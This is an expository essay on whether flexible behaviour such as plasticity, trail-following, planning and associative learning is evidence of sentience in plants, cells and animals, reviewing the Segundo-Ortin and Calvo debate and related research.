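# Inferring Sentience from Flexible Behaviour: Evidence, Analogy and the Burden of Proof

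## Sentience, flexible behaviour and the argument that connects them

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain, warmth, hunger or the sight of a colour. Nobody can observe another creature's experiences directly, so researchers rely on indirect signs, many of them behavioural. Scientists now widely accept that mammals are sentient, but they dispute whether fish, crabs and insects are. The most marginal disputed cases are nematode worms, single cells and plants. Many of these organisms behave flexibly, meaning that their behaviour changes with experience, need or circumstance instead of following a fixed pattern. Some researchers take this as a sign of sentience. Others agree that the behaviour is flexible but reject the inference to sentience, or doubt that the behaviour is as flexible as it looks.

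Plants are the hardest case. *Plant sentience?* (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) was a target article in the journal *Animal Sentience* and drew a long exchange of commentaries. Both authors are philosophers at the University of Murcia in Spain, where Calvo heads a laboratory for the study of minimal intelligence. They observed that researchers take more and more animal species seriously as candidates for sentience but forget plants or rule them out. They argued that researchers do this because they mistakenly believe plant behaviour is hardwired, with a stimulus simply setting off a built-in response, and because they underestimate what electrical signalling does inside plants. They proposed that plants might be sentient and that scientists should investigate this as rigorously as they do with animals.

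The dispute over plant consciousness began before the article. *The Secret Life of Plants*, a 1970s bestseller, claimed that plants enjoy Beethoven and can read minds. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin*, the book left scientists with a lasting bias against research on plant cognition. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, had disputed twelve core claims made by proponents of plant consciousness. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants*, had then made a fuller case for consciousness in vascular plants, which have internal vessels for water and sugars.

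The 2023 article drew thirty commentaries, many of them hostile. The commentators included the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, the animal-welfare scientist Donald Broom, the plant scientists Paul Struik and Tom Bennett, the ethologist Carel ten Cate and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Yoram Gutfreund argued that questions about sentience are cultural, not scientific. Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin were friendlier, and complained that researchers apply a double standard to animals and plants.

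Five biologists, Jon Mallatt, David Robinson, Michael Blatt, Andreas Draguhn and Lincoln Taiz, contributed twice. In the earlier piece Robinson, Blatt and colleagues denied that published evidence supports the claims about plant signalling. Then, on 28 April, came the commentary that gave the dispute its best-known phrase. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, granted that the target article was less speculative and more evidence-based than earlier writing on the idea. They had six complaints about Segundo-Ortin and Calvo all the same:

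- They start from a false dichotomy, on which plants must be either hardwired or sentient.
- They do not accept the full burden of proof for an extraordinary claim.
- They redefine accepted cognitive terms in a confusing way.
- They imply that single cells are conscious.
- They do not adopt the most parsimonious explanations of plant behaviour, the ones that assume least.
- They downplay the counterevidence.

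The side that bears the burden of proof must supply evidence or lose the argument. Calvo and Segundo-Ortin ended the exchange with a reply on double standards, terminology, neurophysiology and ethics, which settled little. *A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) argues that the debate cannot progress in its present state because proponents rely on similarities in behaviour and physiology.

### Feeling, pain and cognition

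Some of the disagreement is over what "sentience" means. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch (2022) distinguish two senses. In the broad sense, it is the capacity for any subjective experience, including a neutral one such as seeing grey. In the narrow sense, it is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning those that feel good or bad. Animal welfare law is mostly about the narrow sense. The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006, for example, allows ministers to extend protection to invertebrates on scientific evidence that they can experience pain or suffering.

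Segundo-Ortin and Calvo wrote about felt states in general, including sensory ones, and Terrill and Veit (2024), in *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied*, read them as using the broad sense of sentience. On that reading, a plant that dimly felt light on its leaves but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would count as sentient. Brooks Pribac objected that most people take the word to imply valence, that there is no evidence of valenced states in plants, and that the usage therefore misleads and may trivialise the sentience of animals. Her objection does not refute the hypothesis, but it does point to a mismatch between the broad sense and the available tests. Researchers built most of these tests to detect pain, so a plant could fail every one and still be sentient in the broad sense. "Sentience" without a qualifier means the broad capacity, and it is better to specify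 pain or pleasure when only those are at issue.

Pain has a sensory component, which carries the location and character of the injury, and an affective component, which is the part that hurts and has valence. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised receptors, and it can occur without any feeling. For example, a person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back by reflex and feels the pain only after the movement has begun, so nociception rather than pain explains the withdrawal. An animal that jerks away from heat has therefore shown only nociception. Walters (2018), in *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, noted that most definitions of pain include sentience, and that since nobody can prove sentience in another species, researchers must rely on several lines of indirect evidence.

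Cognition is the most ambiguous of these terms. Researchers in animal behaviour mostly follow Sara Shettleworth, who defines it as the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. That definition does not require experience, and a very simple mechanism can satisfy it. In *Plant sentience*, ten Cate (2023) was willing to grant plants cognition in this sense, but objected to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo inferring it from behaviour that is adaptive, flexible, anticipatory and goal-directed. He argued that this replaces the question of how a behaviour comes about with the question of what benefit it brings. He gave the example of black-headed gulls, which remove eggshells from the nest after the chicks hatch. This protects the brood, because the shells' white insides attract predators, but the gull need not know that. Niko Tinbergen's group identified the colours, sizes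 and shapes that trigger the removal. When Segundo-Ortin and Calvo wrote that a climbing bean shoot which misses its pole "straightens out and tries again", they described the benefit of the movement in words that suggest a purpose behind it.

In the later paper *Don't jump the gun quite yet*, proponents of plant neurobiology (the programme that studies plant signalling and behaviour on the model of animal neuroscience) reply that animal intelligence is a subject for cognitive science, not physiology, and that plant intelligence needs a similarly wide approach. That may be so, but it does not show whether the bean shoot is trying to do anything.

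The flexible behaviour at issue comes in three main forms. Flexible learning is changing behaviour through experience. The standard cases are associative, in which an organism learns that one event goes with another (classical learning) or that an action has a consequence (operant learning). Prioritisation is ordering needs by urgency. It can be measured through motivational trade-offs, as when an animal tolerates more heat to get a sweeter reward. Integrated behaviour is the whole organism acting in a coordinated way on information from many of its parts. This last form is particularly contentious in plants. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, pointed out that a plant has no central processor and that each organ handles information locally, though he left room for something like cognition to emerge from the organs together.

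### Markers

A marker is an observable trait that researchers take to raise the probability of sentience. The method dates from at least 1991, when a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up seven criteria for pain in animals. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) found some of these too narrow, because they required opioid receptors or structures like the human cortex, and others too easy to meet, because a reflex could satisfy them. They proposed eight criteria of their own. Four concern the nervous system: receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that integrate different senses, pathways between the two, and responses to painkillers or to the body's equivalents. The other four concern behaviour: the animal weighs harm against reward, protects an injury flexibly (for instance by tending the wound), learns by association to avoid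 harm, and shows that it values a painkiller when injured.

On this list, an animal counts as flexible if it can respond to the same harmful stimulus in different ways, depending on its situation. It need not plan or reflect. This standard can be easy to meet, since even a sea anemone, which has no central nervous system, has reflexes that a second stimulus, such as another anemone, can inhibit. Crump and colleagues therefore asked for kinds of flexibility that are likely to need centralised processing.

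No single criterion is conclusive. Receptors for harmful stimuli raise the probability of pain slightly, much as having eyes raises the probability of conscious vision. High confidence that an animal meets three criteria counts as substantial evidence, five as strong and seven or more as very strong. True crabs met five. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe the list as permanently provisional. Researchers try many plausible tests on many species, see which results cluster together, and revise the list as they learn more about the mechanisms behind them.

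Some critics reject the whole approach. Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, objected that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. But Mallatt and Feinberg (2022), in *Decapod sentience*, praised the framework and found it plausible that major groups of decapods (the order of crabs, lobsters and shrimps) are sentient. Their main complaint was that the list credits classical learning as well as operant learning, which they consider stronger evidence. Mallatt is also the leading sceptic about plant sentience. He thinks sentience can be inferred from behaviour and anatomy, but that plants do badly by this method.

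### The argument in four steps

One argument underlies nearly all of these exchanges. Let F be a flexible behaviour, such as learning a new way to avoid harm.

1. The organism does F.
2. In beings whose sentience nobody doubts, F goes with felt experience.
3. Nothing about this organism blocks the comparison with those beings.
4. So the organism is probably sentient.

Whether an organism does F has to be tested by experiments on that organism, with controls that rule out simpler processes that look the same from outside. An animal that shies away from everything after an injury may have learned what hurt it, or may only have become more sensitive, as jellyfish can. The description of the behaviour matters as much as the data, because broad definitions can make the premise true by stipulation. Ten Cate's point about the bean shoot and the complaint about redefined terms both apply here. Bennett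 accepts that plants anticipate starvation and adjust their growth before it sets in, but he allows that even this may be a hardwired response to a cue that predicts starvation.

The link between F and experience needs separate evidence, mostly from humans, who can report what they feel. Researchers compare what people do when they are aware of a stimulus with what they do when they are not. If people can do F as well without awareness, F is weak evidence of experience. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a link. Crump and colleagues suggest that pleasure and pain help an animal to pursue benefits and avoid harms, and that feeling may supply a common currency for comparing needs as different as food and safety. However, the human comparison is missing for motivational trade-offs. Brown and Birch could not say whether anyone had investigated whether people make these trade-offs as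 well without conscious experience. Browning and Birch report Dawkins's warning that welfare scientists who find an emotion-like state in an animal tend to assume that the animal feels it, although some such states in humans appear to be unconscious.

Bennett's commentary attacks this link. He quoted Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's conclusion that, since plants share many cognitive abilities with animals, "there is no reason to assume that they are incapable of sentience too". He replied that this amounts to saying that because one thing exists, we cannot rule out another. He is right about that sentence, because a lack of reasons against a claim is not a reason for it. But he also made the much stronger claim that no number of findings about plant cognition can count towards sentience. This holds only if cognition is exactly as likely without feeling as with it. Bennett supported his claim only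 by remarking that cognition and sentience are fundamentally different, and if the claim were true, it would also undermine much of the behavioural case for sentience in crabs, fish and bees.

A defeater is a fact that blocks the comparison. Browning and Birch borrow an example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. A paramecium, a single cell covered in beating hairs, backs away from a strong salt solution and swims off in another direction, or discharges defensive threads. The same behaviour in a fish would look like pain, but almost everyone thinks the cell's lack of a central nervous system defeats the inference. Sceptics about fish sentience make the same argument from fishes' lack of a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with conscious experience in humans. Defenders reply that different structures can do the same job, just as crabs and mammals both see with differently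 built eyes. According to Browning and Birch, nobody has a theory of defeaters that explains in a principled way why one absence should count and another should not. The evidence at this step is anatomical and physiological. It includes the dispute over whether plants have anything like neurotransmitters, and the complaint that the proponents imply consciousness in single cells also belongs here.

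The conclusion "probably sentient" depends on the three premises and on how likely sentience was before anyone looked at the evidence. This is the basis for the complaint that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, which ten Cate also made when he said that he would expect solid evidence for an "extraordinary hypothesis". The dispute over parsimony also arises here, since it concerns which explanation to prefer when several fit the behaviour.

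### Weak and strong versions

This argument has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, F raises the probability that the organism is sentient. This requires only that F be more likely if the organism is sentient than if it is not. The probability may start very low and stay low. On the strong version, F, perhaps with some supporting facts, is enough to justify ascribing sentience.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2022), in *Pain sentience criteria and their grading*, defend a strong version of the argument in the case of pain. They think some of the eight criteria overlap and others are uninformative. They would leave out nociceptors, for example, because the question is whether nociception or felt pain explains what the animal does. They keep four criteria, and hold that flexible learning and prioritisation, together with relevant data on brain organisation, are enough to ascribe felt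 pain to an animal.

In *Animal sentience research*, their reply to commentators, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) reject a short list of indicators. They argue that because there is no consensus on which indicators are best, a short list would rest the whole assessment on a few contested items. A long list is also more practical for species that few people have studied, because someone is more likely to have tested at least some of the items. They claim only that the criteria together shift the probability of sentience, and that for each one, the possibility that an animal meets it without feeling is too large to ignore.

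One clear case of F without feeling refutes the claim that F is sufficient for feeling, but the weak version survives as long as F remains more common with feeling than without it. Rat spinal cords that researchers have disconnected from the brain still show simple associative learning, so if a severed cord feels nothing, learning of that kind cannot be sufficient. Crump and colleagues warn against concluding that no associative learning is evidence of feeling just because some of it is unconscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg can answer that the learning they mean has to be flexible and that they also require a suitable brain. Each added requirement makes their claim safer but reduces the number of organisms it covers.

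The strong version of the argument does not obviously cover plants, because they have no brain whose organisation could provide supporting evidence. Proponents would have to show that the vascular system plays the same role. In their closing reply, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin conceded that cognition, "by itself, does not imply sentience", which in practice leaves them with the weak version. The strength of that version depends on how much more likely the plant's behaviour would be with feeling than without, and nobody can put a figure on this even for crabs. When asked to give their markers numerical weights, Crump and colleagues refused because, they said, present knowledge of sentience does not allow a quantitative answer.

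## Kinds of flexible behaviour, from plasticity to planning

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo trace the exclusion of plants to the belief that plant behaviour is hardwired. Showing that this belief is false removes one reason to think plants are not sentient, but it gives a reason to think they are sentient only if all behaviour that is not hardwired must be felt. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues criticised that assumption as a false dichotomy.

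The complaint is partly unfair. In their 2021 review, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo treat cognition and consciousness as separate questions, so someone who accepts plant cognition still has to ask whether plants feel anything. But their main support for taking plant sentience seriously is a list of flexible behaviours, and the list supports it only if flexibility and feeling tend to occur together.

Some researchers think an organism can have cognition without sentience. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, attributes cognition to an organism that integrates several signals according to context, selects flexibly among responses, uses information beyond the immediate stimulus and adjusts as a whole. She thinks plants can meet these criteria, but that meeting them supports only a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition. Damasio and Damasio (2023), in *Sensing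 is a far cry from sentience*, similarly hold that a plant can detect things and respond appropriately without feeling anything.

It helps to ask what mechanism would be enough to produce each behaviour. If a mechanism without feeling is enough, the behaviour is weak evidence of sentience, unless there is reason to think that feeling would make the behaviour more common.

### Developmental plasticity

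Developmental plasticity is the capacity of one genome to build different bodies in different conditions. Zebra finches, which are Australian songbirds, make a particular call to their eggs in the last days before hatching, but only when the day's temperature rises above 26°C. Mariette and Buchanan (2016), in *Prenatal acoustic communication programs offspring for high posthatching temperatures in a songbird*, played this call to eggs in an incubator and ordinary contact calls to a control group, then put the hatchlings into nest boxes of different temperatures. At 13 days old, chicks that had heard the heat call weighed less the hotter their nest was, while control chicks weighed more. Being light in a hot nest seems to be an advantage, since females that had been light in hot nests, or heavy in cool ones, raised more young in their first breeding season.

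The chicks' growth is adaptive, flexible and anticipatory, three of the four properties that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo look for when they attribute cognition to plants. Zebra finches may well be sentient, but nobody would cite their growth as evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity* (2023) that sentience in animals is a complex product of development and does not guide it. He concludes that we should not treat plastic growth in plants as evidence of sentience either, however natural it is to call it a "decision".

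The finch result is in dispute. In *Progressive postnatal hearing development limits early parent-offspring vocal communication*, Anttonen, Christensen-Dalsgaard and Elemans recorded responses to sound in the brainstems of young zebra finches. They found none two days after hatching, and at four days they found responses only to very loud sounds. If hatchlings are deaf, embryos almost certainly are too. Two of the paper's three reviewers found the evidence convincing. The third rejected the study, arguing among other things that the clicks came too fast for immature nervous systems and that many adults, who can certainly hear, failed to respond to the test tones. Birch's argument doesn't depend on the finch result, because it needs only an example of adaptive growth that no feeling directs, such as skin tanning.

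The climbing vine *Boquila trifoliolata* also responds to its surroundings through growth. Its leaves come to resemble those of the plant it climbs in size, shape, colour and orientation, and a single vine can match two different hosts one after the other. The mimicry does not require contact with the host. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo list several proposed explanations: airborne chemicals, genes transferred from the host, and a primitive kind of vision. The vine shows that a plant can adjust its form to its surroundings within one lifetime, and over a much wider range than the finches can. Even if it had something like eyes, that would show that it detects shapes but leave open whether it experiences them.

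Proponents of plant sentience reply to Birch that animals don't need feeling to steer their growth because they have muscles for quick responses. Plants do most things by growing, they argue, so any feeling they had would have to act through growth. I think this is a fair point about where to look for sentience in plants, but it does not make plastic growth evidence of it.

### Fixed rules that look like weighing

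Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and a female must eventually leave one patch of hosts to look for a better one. The best time to leave depends on how rich the patch is and how much of it she has used. Behavioural ecologists have modelled her behaviour with a simple rule. She arrives with a certain tendency to stay, which fades with time and increases with each egg she lays, and she leaves when it falls below a threshold. Under this rule, she stays longer in richer patches without comparing one patch with another, although leaving at about the right time can make her seem to be comparing costs and benefits.

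A similar rule would account for the Venus flytrap, which proponents cite because it can "count". Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe how the trap closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within 20 to 30 seconds, then releases digestive enzymes only after about five touches. A signal that rises with each touch and fades in between would produce this behaviour, given one threshold for closing and a higher one for digestion. More recent work fits this explanation, as it shows that a single touch can close the trap if it sets off two electrical impulses. The flytrap does store information briefly, but it does not need a concept of number to do so.

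Root foraging is a harder case. In an experiment reported by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, Dener and colleagues divided each pea plant's roots between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a supply that varied around the same average. When the steady pot supplied enough for the plants to live on, they grew more roots there. When it supplied too little, they grew more roots in the variable pot, which sometimes supplied more. One commentator took this to show that plants make rational decisions.

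The switch could arise without the plant comparing the pots. Let *g*(*c*) be the amount a root grows at nutrient concentration *c*, and suppose the curve of *g* bends upwards at low concentrations and flattens out at high ones. At low concentrations, the rich spells in the variable pot add more growth than the poor spells take away, so average growth there, E[*g*(*c*)], is greater than growth at the steady average, *g*(E[*c*]). At high concentrations the inequality reverses. Each root would respond only to the soil around it, but the plant as a whole would appear to switch its attitude to risk. Peas may not work this way, but an experiment would have to rule out this explanation before the result could count as a decision in any demanding sense. Ten Cate's objection to purposive wording applies here too, since "response" may fit the peas just as well as "decision".

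### Following a trail

Proponents of consciousness in single cells point out that some cells can find their way through mazes. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, worked out how they do it.

Many cells move by chemotaxis, which means that they travel towards higher concentrations of an attractive chemical. A cell does this by comparing how many of its receptors the chemical occupies at its front and at its rear, and it needs a difference of about 1%. Over distances of more than 0.5 to 1 millimetre, an ordinary gradient is either too shallow to produce that difference or so concentrated that it saturates the receptors. Tweedy and colleagues also filled their mazes evenly with attractant, so that at the start there was no gradient at all. The route emerges in these steps:

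1. The cells break down the attractant around them with an enzyme on their surface. The concentration is now lower where they are than it is ahead, so they move forward, and they carry this self-made gradient along with them.
2. Attractant diffuses towards the cells from the channels in front, including channels that they have not entered.
3. A dead end holds a limited amount of attractant, and it drains. The open path connects to a large reservoir, which keeps refilling it.
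4. By the time the cells reach the junction, a short dead end is nearly empty. The gradient points down the open path, and most of the cells follow it.

Because diffusion is slow over long distances, the time it takes to clear the attractant from a dead end grows with the square of the dead end's length. In the simulations, fewer than 10% of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, but 40% entered those longer than 600. Real cells behaved much as the model predicted. Amoebas of the genus *Dictyostelium* solved the mazes in about two hours, and mouse pancreatic cancer cells took about two days. Amoebas given a form of the attractant that they could not break down made almost no progress.

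The model predicted that a short dead end leading to a small well of attractant could draw in more cells than the true path, because cells respond to the rate at which attractant arrives, not the total amount. Tweedy and colleagues built mazes of this kind, and the cells entered the dead end. The researchers call this effect a chemotactic mirage. A cell with some representation of the whole maze would have no particular reason to make this mistake.

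Mallatt and colleagues use these results to argue that maze-solving gives no reason to posit consciousness in cells. They are right about these cells, but other organisms solve mazes differently. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell, spreads down all the branches at once and then withdraws from the useless ones. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould cognition, counts this as navigation and likens it to the path planning of autonomous machines, although the mould has physically visited every route it rejects.

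Much of the plant evidence also involves trails. The roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, start to bend upwards before they reach a layer of very salty gel, but salt diffuses out of the layer, so the roots can follow the change in concentration. Pea roots grow more in soil where nutrients are increasing, even when that soil is poorer than soil with a steady supply. The researcher who reported this interpreted it as anticipation of future conditions, but a root that responded to the rate of change instead of the level would do the same.

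### Planning without a trail

Mallatt and colleagues distinguish reactive behaviour, which follows a stimulus, from proactive behaviour, which uses a mental map and memories of the mapped space to reach a goal without a sensory trail. They accept only proactive behaviour as a sign of consciousness.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Each spider began on top of a tall cylinder, from which it could see two raised perches, one of them holding prey. To reach either perch it had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and then choose between two bent poles that led up to the perches by roundabout routes. Clear plastic around the prey kept in any smell. The spiders had never seen the apparatus, yet they chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one, usually two to four times as often.

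The result has held up well. According to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, all 15 species given a similar test did better than chance. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a later version in which one path led to lures made from prey spiders and the other to dead leaves. The spiders had to start by walking directly away from the lures, so heading straight towards the prey would have failed. The spider must retain some information after it leaves the tower, and the usual explanation is that it holds a plan of action in working memory, which keeps information available for short-term use.

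None of this shows directly that the spider is conscious. Mallatt and colleagues call its behaviour "proactive, conscious", but they base this on what they describe as an assumption, that mapped internal representations of the surroundings mark conscious images. Engineers can build a machine that stores a map and plans a route, and few people think such a machine feels anything. The spider experiment is much better evidence than the amoebas in their maze, because it rules out trail-following and points to flexible use of a stored representation. Its value as evidence of experience depends on whether the assumption is right.

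Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that locomotion is a poor way to divide cognitive organisms from the rest, since plants also move, by growing and by changing the water pressure in their cells. On that view, a test designed around walking spiders looks biased against plants. I think the bias lies in the apparatus and could be removed. An experimenter could let a shoot detect a support, remove every cue from it, and see whether the shoot still grew to the right place by a route it had never taken. Mallatt and colleagues object that plant experiments have not removed such cues.

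Among the cases that proponents cite, *Lavatera cretica* comes closest to planning. The leaves of this mallow turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for several days when there is no sun to track. They therefore move without a present stimulus, but a daily rhythm and some trace of earlier sunrises would be enough to explain this. The leaves are repeating an old movement rather than finding a new way to reach a goal.

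There is a practical difficulty too. Plants grow slowly, so a shoot might have to retain its goal for hours or days where a spider needs minutes. Failure would therefore tell us less about a plant than about a spider. It would also leave one kind of sentience untouched, because Mallatt and colleagues have a separate marker for feelings of good and bad, an advanced capacity to learn from reward and punishment. An organism might in principle have such feelings and no map. (They class the nematode worm *C. elegans* with the plants, as a tracker of trails.)

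Being rooted exempts plants from the test, but it may also count against their sentience. An organism that never travels to a distant goal has little use for a mental map of the route. In *Do plants have the cognitive complexity for sentience?* (2023), Solé argues more generally that plants are unlikely to have evolved the complexity that sentience requires, because they stay in one place and adapt by changing their form.

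### The claim that every cell is conscious

The psychologist Arthur Reber's Cellular Basis of Consciousness holds that sentience arose with the first cells and that all living cells have it. If this is right, the differences between these cases are irrelevant to whether an organism is sentient. In *What if all animals are sentient?* Reber concludes that every animal is sentient. He did not at first extend the theory to plants, and Calvo criticised him for it. Reber later defended cell consciousness together with the plant biologist František Baluška, one of the main proponents of plant neurobiology.

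Reber and Baluška argue that life rarely discards a useful adaptation, so whatever produced sentience in bacteria should still be at work in the cells of animals and plants. Mallatt and colleagues reply that traits are often lost in evolution, and that the theory treats having receptors as if it were having conscious perception. They see the plainest form of the hardwired-or-conscious dichotomy in Reber and Baluška's assumption that a cell's actions must be either robotic or conscious. The amoebas are a good counterexample, because their route depends on the maze, the attractant and where the other cells have gone, yet diffusion and an enzyme account for it.

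If all cells are conscious, so are the trillions in a person, yet brain injuries diminish a person's consciousness and the loss of other cells does not. Reber answers that the body's cells "turned over" consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, though each cell kept its own. This is at least consistent, because brain injuries show that our consciousness depends on the brain but cannot show that a liver cell has no experience of its own. Still, it is hard to see what observation could count against this answer, and Reber called his framework speculative.

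The version for plants requires further assumptions. Baluška and his colleagues propose that a plant cell descends from four simpler cells, which became its main body, nucleus, chloroplasts and mitochondria, and that their four consciousnesses merged into one. Mallatt and colleagues say that this proposal comes with no evidence. They also point out that proponents claim, sometimes in the same paper, both that consciousness began with the first cells and that it began with the first plants. When critics complained that Reber had given no supporting data for his original theory, he agreed in *Sentient plants?* and offered a partial remedy.

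Even if the theory that every cell feels were true, it would do little to help arguments from flexible behaviour. A fixed reflex in a living creature would come with feeling just as a planned detour would, so we could not use flexibility to identify which organisms are sentient.

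## Learning as evidence of experience

Learning is on almost every list of behavioural markers of sentience. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo include it among the cognitive abilities of plants, and Crump and colleagues count learning to avoid harm as one of their eight criteria for pain. The reasoning is that an animal that starts to avoid something that has hurt it may do so because the injury felt bad. But researchers use "learning" for several processes, some of which occur in tissue that hardly anyone believes can feel. So it matters which kind of learning an organism shows, and how good the evidence for it is.

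### Habituation and conditioning

Habituation is the fading of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops waking when the trains pass. The slime mould *Physarum*, which has no neurons, learns to ignore quinine or caffeine after repeated exposure, and responds to them again after a period without them. Experimenters have to distinguish habituation from sensory adaptation, in which the organism no longer detects the stimulus, and from motor fatigue, in which it can no longer produce the response. They usually check by presenting a new stimulus. An organism that responds to it at full strength can evidently still detect things and move.

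Classical conditioning is learning that one event goes with another. The best-known example is Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at food without any training. After he had repeatedly sounded a metronome before feeding them, they salivated at the metronome alone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because it produces the response from the start, and the metronome the conditioned stimulus. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) lists the typical features of such learning. It is stronger when the stimuli are more intense, closer together in time and paired more often, and it fades if the conditioned stimulus keeps occurring without the unconditioned one. A careful experiment also needs a comparison group that gets both stimuli at unrelated times, because a run of strong stimuli can make an organism more responsive to everything.

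In a typical case of operant conditioning, a rat in a box presses a lever by accident and gets food. After a few trials, the rat presses the lever much more often, perhaps on purpose.

Habituation is the weakest candidate for evidence of feeling. It requires only that a pathway become less responsive with use, and since nothing good or bad follows the stimulus, pleasure and pain would have no obvious function. Classical conditioning does involve something that matters to the organism, such as food or a shock, but the organism may only be transferring an existing reflex to a new trigger. Mallatt and colleagues give the example of the sea hare *Aplysia*, a large marine slug that withdraws its gill when touched. Changes in the strength of a few connections in the reflex pathway are enough to explain how it learns a new trigger for the withdrawal.

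Operant conditioning looks like more promising evidence of experience. To repeat an action that turned out well and drop one that turned out badly, an organism must register the outcome as good or bad in some way. Feeling good or bad would be one way to do this. But experiments on rats show that a spinal cord disconnected from the brain can also learn this way, so if such a cord feels nothing, operant conditioning doesn't require feeling.

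### What a severed spinal cord can learn

The experimenters had cut through each rat's spinal cord in the upper chest. No signal could pass between the brain and the hind legs or tail, but the cord below the cut still worked.

Heat focused on a rat's tail makes the tail flick away, a reflex the spinal cord can produce without the brain. A shock to the tail delays the flick. Joynes and Grau gave rats a mild shock to the leg just before each tail shock, and after this training the leg shock alone delayed the flick. Mallatt and colleagues interpret this as classical conditioning, in which the leg shock took on the effect of the tail shock it had preceded.

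Grau and colleagues went on to show operant learning, with an apparatus that works like this:

1. The rat's hind leg hangs above a dish of salt solution, with an electrode attached to the foot.
2. When the leg drops far enough, the electrode touches the solution and completes a circuit, and a shock makes the leg lift.
3. The leg drifts down again and triggers another shock.
4. As the cycle repeats, the leg stays up for longer each time, so the shocks come less often.

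Lifting the leg is a reflex and shows no learning, but the cord does learn to hold the leg up. Grau's group also gave a second set of rats the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of where their own legs were. Those rats did not learn to keep the leg up, so the shocks do not simply stiffen the muscles. They also did badly later, even when their own movements controlled the shock. The cord therefore responds to the relation between the leg's position and the shock.

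If the spinal cord is not conscious, both kinds of learning can occur without feeling, at least in this simple form. The shock is a punishment only in that it makes the position that led to it less common. An experimenter who saw a whole animal of an unfamiliar species do the same thing might well say it was learning to avoid pain.

Mallatt and colleagues say that they are adopting the dominant view that the spinal cord does not feel. The best support for this view is that people with a complete spinal injury report no feeling from below the break, although their legs can still show reflexes. Strictly, this shows only that the part of the person that talks feels nothing there. Someone could still argue that the cord has a separate experience that it cannot report. That position is consistent, but it implies a second subject in every person with a severed cord, and its only support would be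 spinal learning, which is disputed as evidence of experience.

Other kinds of learning may still be evidence of experience. The spinal cord can improve one response to one event, but nobody has shown that it can try a different response when the first stops working, or apply what it has learned to a new situation. This is why Mallatt and colleagues require an *advanced* capacity for operant learning in their marker for feelings of good and bad. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who study the evolution of learning and consciousness, have a more detailed proposal about where simple learning ends.

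### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka call the kind of learning they have in mind unlimited associative learning. "Unlimited" means that the range of things an individual could learn is open-ended, not that it is infinite. An organism with this capacity can do all of the following:

- It treats a combination of features as something different from its parts, so it can learn that a blue square with a lemon smell means food although neither blue nor lemon does alone.
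- It learns about stimuli and actions that are new to it, and not only those that evolution has already connected to a reflex.
- It can connect two events when the first ends before the second begins. Psychologists call this trace conditioning, because the organism needs a lasting trace of the first event.
- It can build one association on another. Having learned that a light predicts food, it can learn that a tone predicts the light. This is second-order conditioning.
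- It can quickly revise the value of something when circumstances change, for example when a signal for food becomes a signal for danger.

A sea hare's conditioned reflex falls well short of this, and so does the rat's cord.

Ginsburg and Jablonka call the capacity a transition marker, an idea they take from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. It is hard to say which single feature makes something alive, but a system that can pass on an open-ended variety of hereditary information must already have the other features of life, such as a boundary and a metabolism that maintains it. Anyone who finds such heredity can conclude that the transition to life is complete.

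Ginsburg and Jablonka list capacities that most researchers associate with even the simplest consciousness. These include binding separate features into one percept, making information widely available in the brain, attending selectively, holding information over time, evaluating it flexibly and distinguishing one's own body from the world. They argue that an animal needs all of these for unlimited associative learning. For instance, recognising a compound stimulus requires binding, trace conditioning requires a memory that outlasts the stimulus, and changing a signal's value requires a flexible evaluation system. They conclude that an animal that can learn in this way has all these capacities and is therefore conscious.

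On this view, most vertebrates meet the criteria, along with some arthropods, including honeybees, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Nematodes, sea hares and jellyfish have shown only limited learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore place the transition around the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when animals with complex bodies spread rapidly. No plant has shown any of the abilities on the list.

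An animal that shows the marker has completed the transition, but one that lacks it may still feel something. People with severe amnesia, for example, can fail at trace conditioning while being obviously conscious. This is no problem for the proposal, which concerns the kind of nervous system a species has evolved, not the abilities of each individual. But it does mean that failing to find the marker in plants or nematodes wouldn't show that they lack experience, only that this particular evidence for it is missing.

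The most basic objection is that the argument moves from what a system does to what it feels. Someone can accept that unlimited learning requires binding, memory and flexible evaluation, and still doubt that these are enough for experience. The listed features accompany consciousness in humans, but the argument succeeds only if having all of them amounts to being conscious. Ginsburg and Jablonka think it does, because they see nothing further that consciousness requires. A critic who believes that feeling depends on a particular kind of biological tissue, or on a particular pattern of feedback in the brain, will think the list is incomplete.

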